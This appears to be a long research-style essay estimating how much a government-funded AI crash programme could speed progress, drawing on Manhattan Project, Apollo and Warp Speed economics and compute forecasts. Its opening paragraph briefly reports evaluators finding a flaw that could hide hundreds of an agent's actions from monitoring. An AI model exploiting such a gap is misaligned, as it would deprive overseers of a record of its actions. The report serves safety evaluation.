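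More testers might have found the flaws sooner, but OpenAI still had to repair them before it could resume training, and repairs also need testing. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses in October, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw that affected the safeguards on its released products, but the evaluators had not checked this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

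Anthropic also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), though it had plenty of money. At the end of June it had more cash than any company except Google, Berkshire Hathaway and the banks, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

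OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems appear. If a larger budget doubled the pace of research, each day of a pause would delay twice as much progress. A state programme could reduce the delay by building several separate research systems, so work could continue in one while engineers repaired another. It would still have to stop all of them if they shared a flaw.

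## What past crash programmes bought with their money

Building spare research systems so that work can continue during safety pauses would mean paying for the same thing several times to avoid delay. Every crash programme similarly accepts much higher costs to finish sooner. Governments have run enough of them since the 1940s to give some idea of when the extra cost is worth it.

### How money buys time

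When nobody knows which method will work, a programme can try several at once. Suppose there are five, each has a 30% chance of success, and the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

*Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) gives the chance that at least one of N routes succeeds as 1 − q^N, where q is the chance that a single route fails. Each new route helps less than the one before. If q is 0.7, the second route adds 21 percentage points, the fifth adds 7, and a sixth would add 5.

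Trying the five routes one after another gives the same 83% chance of success, and usually costs less because the programme can stop at the first success. If each route takes two years and $1 billion, trying them in turn takes an average of 5.5 years and $2.8 billion. Trying them all at once takes two years and $5 billion, so the programme pays an extra $2.2 billion on average to finish about 3.5 years earlier.

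This works much less well if the routes can all fail for the same reason. Suppose all five depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and that each route then has a 60% chance of working. Any single route still has a 30% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to

0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) ≈ 49%

A programme can also build the factory before it knows whether the product works, so that the factory is ready at about the same time as the tests end. It then risks the money spent on the factory. If the factory costs $1 billion and the product has a 60% chance of passing its tests, the programme loses $400 million on average, assuming it cannot use the factory for anything else.

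Priority orders and purchase guarantees also save time. Priority orders work faster because existing factories can fill them, while guarantees encourage suppliers to build new factories.

### Why each further month costs more

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes an example of this trade-off that the economist Richard Nelson worked out in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building a prototype takes 20 months, costs $10 million, and shows whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. Developing a good design takes another 20 months and $50 million, while a poor one takes another 50 months and $100 million. The air force can build several prototypes at once and develop the best.

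With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is 0.6² = 36%, so the expected time is

20 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50 = 50.8 months

The same calculation for other numbers of prototypes gives this table.

| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time | Extra cost per month saved, compared with one prototype fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | – |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | none (the cost falls) |
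| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $0.6 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $2.2 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $4.8 million |

The second prototype saves both time and money because it often spares the air force from developing a poor design. After that, each additional month saved costs more than the last. No number of prototypes can bring the total below 40 months, since even a good design takes 20 months to test and 20 to develop. The air force could also save money by building one prototype at a time and giving up on poor designs until the third attempt. This would cost $80.4 million on average but take 65.7 months.

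Real programmes also speed up by adding staff, though each new person adds less as the team grows, and by starting one step before the previous step has produced all its results. Both methods become more expensive the further a programme pushes them. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied this trade-off between speed and cost in 29 product innovations, using estimates from the managers who ran them. Evidence from factories that American companies set up abroad suggests that speeding up raises costs most steeply for large projects and for technology that nobody has sold before, and a state AI programme would involve both.

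Some practitioners denied that faster projects cost more. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's missile programme, insisted that the fastest approach was also the cheapest. A slow project has to pay for offices and staff for longer, so he may have been right about projects that were badly short of money. His argument is weaker for a project that already has most of the money it can use.

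How much a government should pay for speed depends on what it gains from having the result earlier. In Scherer's models, larger benefits justify trying more approaches at once, but there is more reason to try them one at a time when each attempt teaches researchers how to improve the next.

### The Manhattan Project

By 1942, physicists knew that an atomic bomb was possible in principle. The German chemist Otto Hahn had discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, and within months several scientists realised that this could set off a chain reaction. Physicists had also identified two materials for a bomb, uranium-235 and plutonium, but nobody had made more than tiny amounts of either. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and it is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it takes an enormous industrial effort.

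The committee in charge could not tell which production method would work best. On 23 May 1942 it recommended pursuing all four methods then under study as fast as possible, according to Gosling's official history for the US Department of Energy. That autumn it considered pursuing only the electromagnetic method, which separates uranium with large magnets, but James Conant, one of the programme's leaders, dissuaded it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

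The committee had good reason not to rely on one method. Scherer points out that the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but the programme cancelled its production plant in November 1942. The uranium for the Hiroshima bomb came from several plants working in sequence, because each method was most efficient at a different stage of enrichment.

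Germany's failure also shows the value of parallel routes. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that German scientists measured graphite incorrectly and concluded they could not use it in a reactor. They then depended on heavy water from a single large plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

The Americans tried several methods of enriching uranium during the war, but Ord thinks they settled too early on one basic design for the most promising method, the centrifuge. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union got centrifuges to work with fairly minor changes, and centrifuges became about 50 times as efficient as the other methods.

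Most of the Manhattan Project's money paid for plants. Ord puts the total up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, about two thirds of it for construction. 60% of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the uranium plants stood, and 20% went to the plutonium site at Hanford in Washington State. Only 8% went to all the scientific work. The two largest uranium plants had cost $512 million and $478 million by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

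The programme committed to these plants before it had proof that they would work. The chemical company DuPont agreed to join the plutonium effort on 3 October 1942, two months before the first reactor in Chicago produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to a chronology by the American Institute of Physics. The army chose the Hanford site the following month. By mid-1944 the project, which had existed mainly on paper 22 months earlier, employed 125,310 people, according to the Nuclear Secrecy blog (2013).

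Priority for supplies mattered as much as money because the war had made many materials scarce. The Manhattan District's *General Priorities Program*, an official record, says the project could give urgent orders the highest rating, AAA, and buy machine tools without the usual approval. Ord dates the project's general AA-1 rating to September 1942, but the official record gives 1 July 1944, so the AAA ratings may have mattered more in the early years.

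Even so, the project could not get enough copper for the electromagnetic plant's magnets. Defence demand far exceeded what the country could supply, as General Leslie Groves, who led the project, recalls in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025). The Treasury lent the project more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to use instead, a loan no private company could have arranged.

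But money and priority could not create more top physicists. Ord estimates that any country would have found it very hard to gain many more of them during those years. The United States had an unusual number, partly because so many Jewish scientists had fled Europe.

Five countries worked on an atomic bomb during the war, so we can guess what would have happened without the money. The United States spent only $15 million in the three years before its full commitment, then more than a hundred times as much in the next three. The other four countries committed far less, and none finished a bomb before the war ended. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after Hiroshima and tested a bomb in August 1949, with the help of stolen American designs. Without the crash programme, the first bomb would probably have come at least several years later, at the end of the 1940s or after.

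The Manhattan Project also went far over budget. Early estimates were about $148 million for 1942–44, but it had cost $2.2 billion by 1946 (Stine, 2009, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*). In February 1944, leading members of Congress approved in effect unlimited funding without knowing what it was for. A peacetime programme would probably not survive a fifteenfold increase in cost.

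### Apollo

In May 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing people on the Moon before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. The programme cost $19.4 billion between 1960 and 1973, according to Stine, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The Saturn V rocket alone took $6.4 billion. (Apollo's own spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP, while the 0.8% in the Apollo-scale budget covers all of NASA.)

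By May 1961, engineers knew the physics of a flight to the Moon, and both the United States and the Soviet Union had put people into space. Work on the Saturn V's F-1 engine had begun in the 1950s. But nobody had built a rocket as large as the Saturn V, joined two spacecraft in orbit or landed people on another world.

Money let engineers test equipment on a scale that a normal budget would not have allowed. The flame in the F-1 rocket engine could become unstable and destroy the engine within a fraction of a second, and no theory explained how to prevent this. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the flame would steady itself, and changed the design until it did. This took roughly 2,000 full-scale tests.

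NASA also saved time by flight-testing all the stages of the Saturn V together rather than one after another. It launched the complete rocket on the first attempt, in November 1967, and the third Saturn V carried a crew around the Moon in December 1968. From 1962 Apollo also had the government's highest priority rating for materials.

Haste in the Apollo programme contributed to a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967. NASA flew no crews for the next 21 months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft. An earlier and less hurried review might have prevented both the deaths and the delay.

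Without Apollo's funding, a Moon landing would have come much later, if at all. NASA's long-range plan of 1959 had put it after 1970, and President Dwight Eisenhower had been unwilling to pay for it. After the last landing in December 1972, nobody set foot on the Moon again for more than fifty years. There was little commercial reason to go, and no private company would have paid for a landing, so Apollo was quite different from an effort to speed up an industry that is already growing fast.

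### Operation Warp Speed

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to produce Covid vaccines. Its budget began at about $10 billion and grew to roughly $18 billion by the autumn. It supported six vaccines based on three methods, so a problem with one method would not have ruined the programme.

Much of the science behind the Covid-19 vaccines was ready before the pandemic. Work on the related diseases SARS and MERS had shown which viral protein a vaccine should target and how to keep it in the right shape. Researchers had also spent years learning to use messenger RNA, which carries instructions for cells to make that protein. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days.

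Vaccine makers normally wait for the results of large trials before they pay for mass production. Operation Warp Speed paid them to produce doses during the trials, even though the government would have to throw away any that did not work. It agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses once the company delivered an authorised vaccine. It also gave vaccine makers priority for scarce supplies.

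Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after the virus's sequence became public. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years. A third vaccine, from Johnson & Johnson, followed in February 2021 and a fourth, from Novavax, in 2022. US regulators never authorised the other two.

Money could not shorten every step. The trials had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the virus to compare the groups, and regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. Results came sooner because the epidemic was severe and infections were frequent. Production also fell behind plan. By the end of January 2021, companies had released about 64 million doses, roughly a third of what they were due to deliver by the end of March. Contamination at a factory in Baltimore later ruined millions of Johnson & Johnson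 doses.

Pfizer took no US government money for development, and its partner BioNTech had a grant from the German government. The first vaccine would therefore probably have arrived at about the same time without Warp Speed. Moderna was a much smaller company and relied on federal money for its large trial, so without that money its vaccine would probably have come months later. The programme mainly made more doses available sooner.

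### Four programmes with weaker or disputed results

Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. The money paid for more and larger research grants, new laboratory buildings, and the training of many young scientists. It also helped complete the first sequence of the human genome. Pierre Azoulay and three other economists estimated in 2019 that each additional $10 million of NIH funding led to two to three more private patents. That is evidence of a return on medical research in general, but it doesn't show that suddenly doubling the budget was a good way to spend the money.

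After 2003 the budget hardly grew, and inflation reduced its value. The share of grant applications that succeeded fell from about 30% in 2003 to 20% in 2006, partly because the doubling had drawn in more applicants, who kept applying after the growth ended.

Long grants made the fall worse. Suppose each grant lasts four years and the budget grows by 15% a year. New grants then take up about 30% of each year's budget. If growth stops, the agency still has to pay for earlier grants, so it can fund new ones only with the money freed by those that expire, which is 20% of the budget. The number of new grants falls by a third even though the budget stays the same.

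The campaign against cancer began with the National Cancer Act of December 1971. Some supporters compared the effort to the Moon landing and hoped for a cure by 1976. The National Cancer Institute's budget rose from $233 million in 1971 to over $800 million in 1977.

But researchers did not yet know what caused most cancers, and they later found that cancer is many diseases with different causes. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991, then fell by about a third over the next three decades. This was largely because fewer people smoked, though screening and better treatments also helped.

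The campaign still paid for a network of cancer centres, a national system of cancer statistics, and many clinical trials. A large search for viruses that cause human cancer found few, but it produced methods that later helped researchers identify HIV. Research in the 1970s into genes that can cause cancer led to targeted drugs around 2000. Much of this progress came decades later than the campaign's supporters had promised, and some would have come anyway.

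Japan's Fifth Generation project was one of two programmes in the 1980s that tried to speed up AI itself. The government started it in 1982 and spent about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million) on it over the following decade. The project aimed to build computers with many processors that would reason by formal logic and, people hoped, understand ordinary language. By 1992 its largest machines had roughly reached the lower end of the project's speed target. They could not do what the early publicity had suggested, and few customers wanted them because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap. The project trained many Japanese computer scientists and produced research on parallel computing, but it did not create a new industry.

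The US military research agency DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force an assistant for pilots, and the navy a system for managing battles. The vehicle could eventually follow roads at modest speeds but was far from ready for a battlefield. From 1987 a new manager cut much of the funding for AI and moved money towards faster computers.

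DARPA's money helped develop parallel computers and speech recognition, and supported early self-driving research at Carnegie Mellon University. A military planning tool that drew on this research helped the army move supplies during the Gulf War of 1990–91. DARPA later claimed that the savings had repaid thirty years of its spending on AI. The agency was judging its own success, and those thirty years of spending covered much more than this one programme.

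A larger budget could not have produced today's AI in the 1980s. One of the fastest computers of 1990 performed roughly 10 billion operations a second. At that speed, the calculations for GPT-4 would take

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁵ seconds

or about 67 million years. A thousand such computers would have cost far more than the whole initiative and still needed 67,000 years. Researchers also lacked suitable methods and the huge amounts of text that the internet later provided.

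### What separated the successes from the rest

| Programme | What researchers knew at the start | Goal | Could the main inputs grow quickly? | Did the funding last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | the physics, but not how to produce the material | a working bomb | plants yes, top scientists no | yes |
| Apollo | the physics and much of the engineering | a landing by 1970 | yes, over several years | until the landing |
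| Operation Warp Speed | the target and several ways to reach it | doses of a safe vaccine | yes, but more slowly than planned | yes |
| NIH doubling | different in each field | better health in general | laboratories yes, senior scientists slowly | no |
| Cancer campaign | little about most causes | a cure | money and buildings yes, understanding no | mostly |
| Fifth Generation | no method that worked at scale | machines that reason | engineers yes, computing power too little | for the planned decade |
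| Strategic Computing | no method that worked at scale | three military systems | engineers yes, computing power too little | AI funding fell from 1987 |

All three successes began when researchers could already describe a physical route to the goal. Lasting funding was not enough, since the Fifth Generation project had a decade of it and still failed. Strategic Computing had fairly definite goals, but nobody knew how to reach them. Seven programmes are too few to separate these factors properly, especially because they tend to go together. When engineers know what to build, it is easier to set a clear goal and keep politicians interested in it.

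According to Stine, the US government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy research over 35 years, more than it spent on Apollo. But the research had several conflicting goals, and its products had to sell in a market whose prices kept changing. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up to support alternatives to oil, closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheap again. In the Manhattan Project and Apollo, by contrast, the government was the customer and could accept a very high price.

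### The bias from remembering successes

People who call for a crash programme usually cite the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Gross and Sampat (2022) note that even people who use wartime research as a model often mention the Manhattan Project rather than the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which started it and dozens of other programmes. A government considering a new programme should compare it with all similar efforts, including the little-known ones.

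This bias can be large. Suppose one crash programme in four reaches its goal, and people remember 90% of the successes but only 30% of the failures. Half of the programmes they remember will then be successes, twice the true share. Nobody has a complete list of crash programmes, so the real figures are unknown. Some failures, such as the Fifth Generation project, are famous because they were so ambitious, which reduces the bias.

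Hindsight also makes the science behind the successes look more settled than it did at the time. In 1942 experts could not choose between the ways of producing bomb material, and the plutonium bomb needed a new and very difficult design. In 1971 some cancer specialists thought a cure was close. Experts' confidence was therefore a poor guide to which programmes would succeed. A better test is whether researchers have already shown the main steps on a small scale and can calculate what a larger version would need. Scientists could do this for the bomb and the Moon rocket, but not for a cure for cancer or a reasoning machine.

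### How far AI and chips resemble these cases

By this test, making more chips of an existing design resembles the successful programmes. Chipmakers know that the process works and can calculate how many wafers, machines and workers a new fab needs. A government could pay for fabs before demand is certain, as Warp Speed did for vaccine production. Packaging is also a known process, and TSMC expanded its packaging capacity quickly once it invested.

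Developers also have a fairly well-tested basis for larger training runs, because they can use small runs to estimate how accurately a much larger model will predict text. They are less able to forecast which new abilities it will have. Researchers in the 1980s had no comparable method. Today's systems also do useful work for paying customers already, so Strategic Computing is a poor guide to what more computing power would achieve now.

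The search for entirely new methods is closer to the cancer campaign. If AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, no budget can guarantee it by a given date. People also disagree about what would count as AGI, so a programme could spend money for years without agreement on whether it had succeeded. A state could set a clearer goal by choosing something it can measure, such as a certain amount of computing power by a certain date.

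Trying several routes at once would also help less than it did in 1942. Several companies already compete to build the best model, and in the example of five independent routes, adding a sixth raised the chance of success by only five percentage points. Most of these companies use similar methods, and all depend on chips made with ASML's machines, so many could fail or stall for the same reason. A state could help more by paying for methods that private companies neglect.

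The Manhattan Project was also short of scientists, but most of its work needed builders and plant operators, whom it could hire by the tens of thousands. AI research depends more on a small group of experts. If a government quickly doubled its spending on them and then stopped, pay could rise at first and the field could later have too many newcomers, as with the NIH doubling. Chip suppliers would probably also prefer a ten-year guarantee to a larger three-year budget.

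The Manhattan Project is a poor comparison, most clearly because its funding grew by far more than AI funding could. In three years, the project spent more than a hundred times what the United States had spent on the bomb in the previous three. Raising the technology companies' planned 2026 capital spending a hundredfold would bring it to about $83 trillion a year, or 2.7 times US GDP. The defence-scale budget would only about double their spending.

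Priority orders would also achieve less today. The Manhattan Project could take materials and machine tools from users outside atomic research, and it built its main plants in the United States. A state AI programme would mostly take chips from AI companies, and most of the factories it needs are abroad.

Ord's further reasons for caution are that new technologies such as AI are not weapons in themselves, that the world is not on the brink of total war, and that companies now do much of the work that governments did in the 1940s. The Manhattan Project needed only enough material for a few bombs, and Apollo could meet its goal with one landing. AI companies, by contrast, have to keep running their models for millions of users after training them. A government that wanted widespread use as well as a first success would therefore have to keep paying for chips and electricity, or find customers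 who would.

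## How much sooner: an estimate for each budget

In July 2025, Berg and Ho expected a national AI project to produce a two-year gain. The calculation takes only a few lines to repeat, and very little of the gain comes from new money.

### A training run on an Apollo-sized budget

Berg and Ho assume a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, of which 80% pays for hardware. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, rising by 30% a year, and the run gets 40% of that rate. Using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubles the speed. At the end, all the chips work on one run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

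0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho also made a second estimate, based on Nvidia's sales. If sales to American companies kept growing on trend, the United States would have AI chips equal to about 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. They estimate that a 100-day training run on all of them would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, although the assumptions above give only 1.9 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹, about 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3.

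The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Apollo-sized run would be 240 times as large, at 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. At that rate, companies would reach the same size without any project between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2029. A project that got there at the end of 2027 would therefore be 12 to 18 months ahead, or up to two years ahead with the headline figure. The lead could be shorter, because developers publish little about their recent runs and somebody may already have trained a larger model than Grok 4.

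### Prices, power and skipped steps

Berg and Ho acknowledge that they leave out the effect of extra demand on chip prices, but the omission changes the size of the run fairly little. If the project had to pay 24% more, as in the first year of the Apollo case, the run would shrink to about 0.95 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If chip performance per dollar stopped improving, it would shrink to 0.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Either change would set the project back by only about two months.

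Their power estimate is weaker. They calculate that the 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. To get this figure they multiply the chips' rated power by 0.4, because a training run uses 40% of the chips' peak speed. But a chip that is waiting for data still draws power, and a data centre has to be able to supply the peak. Without that step the project needs

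7.4 ÷ 0.4 = 18.5 gigawatts

The true figure lies somewhere in between, and a careful builder would plan for something near the top.

Berg and Ho thought the project could run on the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas power that companies planned to install in 2027, or could expand large sites such as Abilene and requisition electricity from nearby power stations. An 18.5-gigawatt project would need more than twice the power of those gas plants, and nearly as much as the 20 gigawatts of AI capacity that Patel expected the whole country to add in 2026. At $1,500 to $3,500 per kilowatt, the generators would cost $28–65 billion, which a three-year budget of $732 billion could cover. But the turbines would probably arrive too late, so the project would have to divide the run among many existing sites. Epoch AI expects large runs to be spread over several data centres anyway.

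Berg and Ho also point out that developers usually build up to a large run through experiments and smaller runs, which takes time. GPT-4.5 took OpenAI more time and work than expected. A developer that jumped from a run the size of Grok 4's to one 240 times as large would skip most of the runs in which it could have found mistakes cheaply.

### Pooling chips and buying new ones

Berg and Ho note that the $244 billion a year matches the trend in American companies' spending on Nvidia's hardware, which would average about $230 billion a year. It was therefore not really additional money. Private spending has since far exceeded it. If the four largest technology companies all put 65% of their 2026 capital spending into servers and networking, as Alphabet does, they will spend about $475 billion on this equipment in one year, compared with the $195 billion a year that Berg and Ho's project would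 have spent.

So the money arrived without a national project, but it went to many companies and many uses. A project could still pool the existing chips without making new ones. Berg and Ho estimate that putting American compute under one organisation would multiply the largest developer's compute by four to five, which is about one year's growth in the size of the largest runs.

Most of the remaining gain comes from using all of the world's AI computing capacity for a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that a leading run normally uses about 2.5% of that capacity while it lasts, so a run on all of it could be 40 times as large.

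A government would only have to deal with a few owners, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But they rent much of it to OpenAI, Anthropic and other customers. At $10–13 billion a year per gigawatt, renting the project's roughly 17 gigawatts of servers for 100 days would cost $45–60 billion. During that time, the chips couldn't run research experiments or serve customers.

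New money without pooling would achieve much less today. Suppose a project started in 2027, spent the same $244 billion a year for three years ($732 billion in total), and used only chips it had bought itself. If chips kept improving by 30% a year, it could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2029. If the trend from Grok 4 continues, private companies will have reached 2.5 to 6.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then, so the project would still be behind them.

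### How many months extra chips are worth

Suppose the world's AI compute grows by a factor g each year, and a programme multiplies it by m. The programme has then brought compute to a level that the world would otherwise have reached t years later, where g^t = m. Taking logarithms gives

years gained = ln(m) ÷ ln(g)

Estimates of g have come down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's AI chips. At that rate, 1.2 times as many chips gains about two months, and 2.5 times as many gains about nine. According to Epoch AI, the more recent figure of 2.5-fold, for newly sold computing power, is down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived.

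| Yearly growth of compute without the programme | 1.1 times the chips | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 1 month | 2 months | 4 months | 9 months |
| 2.5-fold | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months | 12 months |
| 1.5-fold | 3 months | 5 months | 12 months | 27 months |
| 1.3-fold | 4 months | 8 months | 19 months | 42 months |

The same number of extra chips gains more time when the industry is growing slowly, because the industry would need longer to catch up.

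### The three budgets in 2028 and 2032

The next table estimates how much time each of the three budgets would save if the programme started at the beginning of 2027. These are rough calculations from the supply figures for chips and machines, not published forecasts.

The 2028 figures in the Apollo and defence rows come from the price-and-quantity rule, with an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.5. The extra money is compared with private spending of $1,163 billion, Bank of America's upper figure for 2027. With unlimited funds, a programme could take over the advanced processor capacity that still serves phones and PCs, speed up existing EUV machines and run chips at higher power. Together these steps might add up to 50%.

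The low figures for 2032 come from assuming that AI compute grows in proportion to the extra EUV machines each budget could buy. The high figures for Apollo and defence come from using an elasticity of 2 and assuming that private spending stays at its 2027 level. The high figure for unlimited funds comes from assuming that the extra machines are 50% faster than the rest, that chips run at higher power, and that AI's share of all advanced chipmaking rises from 60% to 90%.

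| Budget case | Extra AI compute in 2028 | Time gained in 2028 | Extra AI compute in 2032 | Time gained in 2032 at 2.5-fold growth | Time gained in 2032 at 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo scale | 2–7% | under 1 month | 4–13% | 1–2 months | 1–4 months |
| Defence scale | 6–23% | 1–3 months | 13–50% | 2–5 months | 4–12 months |
| No limit | 15–50% | 1–5 months | 30–150% | 3–12 months | 8–27 months |

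The 2028 figures are slightly too high because they treat all the chips in use as if companies had bought them during the programme. At 2.5-fold growth a year, only about three quarters of the chips in use in the middle of 2028 will be less than 18 months old. The 2032 figures depend more on private spending. If it keeps rising, the same public budget becomes a smaller part of the total, and the gain moves towards the low end of the range.

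A programme would also speed up the search for better methods. Doubling total spending on researchers and experiments would make that search about 6–14% faster in the first year and 19–30% faster after five years, even allowing for the duplication effect. If the speedup grew steadily in between, methods would be 7 to 13 months ahead after five years, or less if good ideas became harder to find.

The overall lead falls between this lead in methods and the lead in chips, rather than being their sum. A developer with methods ten months ahead and chips four months ahead would be between four and ten months ahead overall. The two leads count roughly equally, because better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, and the compute itself grows about 2.5-fold. In the defence case, AI overall would be five to nine months ahead in 2032. With unlimited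 funding, it would be perhaps five to thirteen months ahead. The Apollo budget could easily double what companies spend on researchers, but it would give them few extra chips for experiments, so its lead would be shorter than in the defence case.

Pooling chips would speed up a single project more than any of these budgets would speed up the field. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a project that gets four to five times the compute gains 18 to 21 months. But this gain happens only once, and it takes the chips from everyone else.

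### When AI does part of the research

If AI systems take over more of the research, a programme could buy research labour by buying chips, and the shortage of experienced people would matter less. AI progress might also begin to speed itself up, and a small push today could then have much larger effects later.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when that would happen. In their model, better methods make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better methods. They want to know whether this loop could make progress accelerate without any more people or chips. It can if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

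- **The return to research:** how much methods improve, in percent, when research effort rises by 1% and stays there. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, because both have recently grown about threefold a year.
- **The gain in capability from better methods:** about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, each time methods become 2.7 times as efficient.
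- **The extra research effort that each point on the index brings:** the least certain of the three.

The last number has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must make AI research at least about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 gave it about 15% more research.

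To see how close the industry is, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points less. At that time it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Since

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

each point brought a gain of about 9%, which is below the threshold.

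Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2–4% per point. Research also depends on more than an engineer's own speed, because experiments still need compute.

However, the gain per point seems to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models do. The threshold also depends on how fast methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold a year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is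 lower and the threshold is higher. The comparison of 9% with 15% is therefore weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, and it doesn't show whether the loop will be self-sustaining in 2028.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats the question as one of probabilities. It separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work AI does per unit of compute, and both have to improve quickly enough. If AI could do only some tasks, people would still have to do the rest, which would limit progress however much work AI did per unit of compute. If AI could do more tasks but no more work per unit of compute, a fixed number of chips would have to be spread across all of them. Tadepalli estimates a value for each factor, where a value above 1 means it improves fast enough. His best estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks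 and 1.07 for the work per unit of compute. The second is barely above 1, and its plausible range runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, progress accelerates by itself with a fixed number of chips and researchers. That share ranges from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. His model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the chips they would need for experiments and training, so the true chance may be lower. His result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues because they ask whether the loop is strong enough today, while he asks whether recent trends would eventually make it strong enough.

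Automated research would make chips, rather than researchers, the scarce input for a government with a large budget. At present, much of the extra money for researchers goes into higher pay. If AI did most of the work, the government could get more research by renting more chips, until it reached the limits of what TSMC, ASML and the memory makers could produce. Chips would become more valuable, and AI companies would bid their price up further.

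Even if AI sped up its own development, the programme's lead would not necessarily last longer. If a programme brings every input forward by six months, progress comes about six months earlier either way. But if progress had become very fast, six months would mean a much larger difference in ability, so even a short lead over a rival country or company could matter greatly.

There is also a revenue loop, in which better models bring in more customers, whose payments buy more chips, which produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already at individual companies. Their full condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds the strength of this loop to that of the research loop, but they have too little data to calculate it. The revenue loop is stronger for one company than for the whole industry, because when all companies have more revenue at once, part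 of the money goes into higher prices.

A national project could weaken this loop by moving chips from paying customers to a giant training run, which would cut the income that pays for the next generation of data centres. The project would need to replace that income or finish before the loss mattered.

### If private spending stops growing

The estimates for 2028 so far assume that companies keep spending more each year, which they cannot do at the present rate for long. Capital spending by the four largest spenders has grown roughly 1.7-fold a year since 2024. The table projects their spending at that rate and compares it with today's US GDP.

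| Year | Spending at 1.7-fold yearly growth | Share of today's US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 2.4% |
| 2027 | $1.2 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.1 trillion | 7% |
| 2029 | $3.6 trillion | 12% |
| 2030 | $6.1 trillion | 20% |
| 2031 | $10.4 trillion | 34% |

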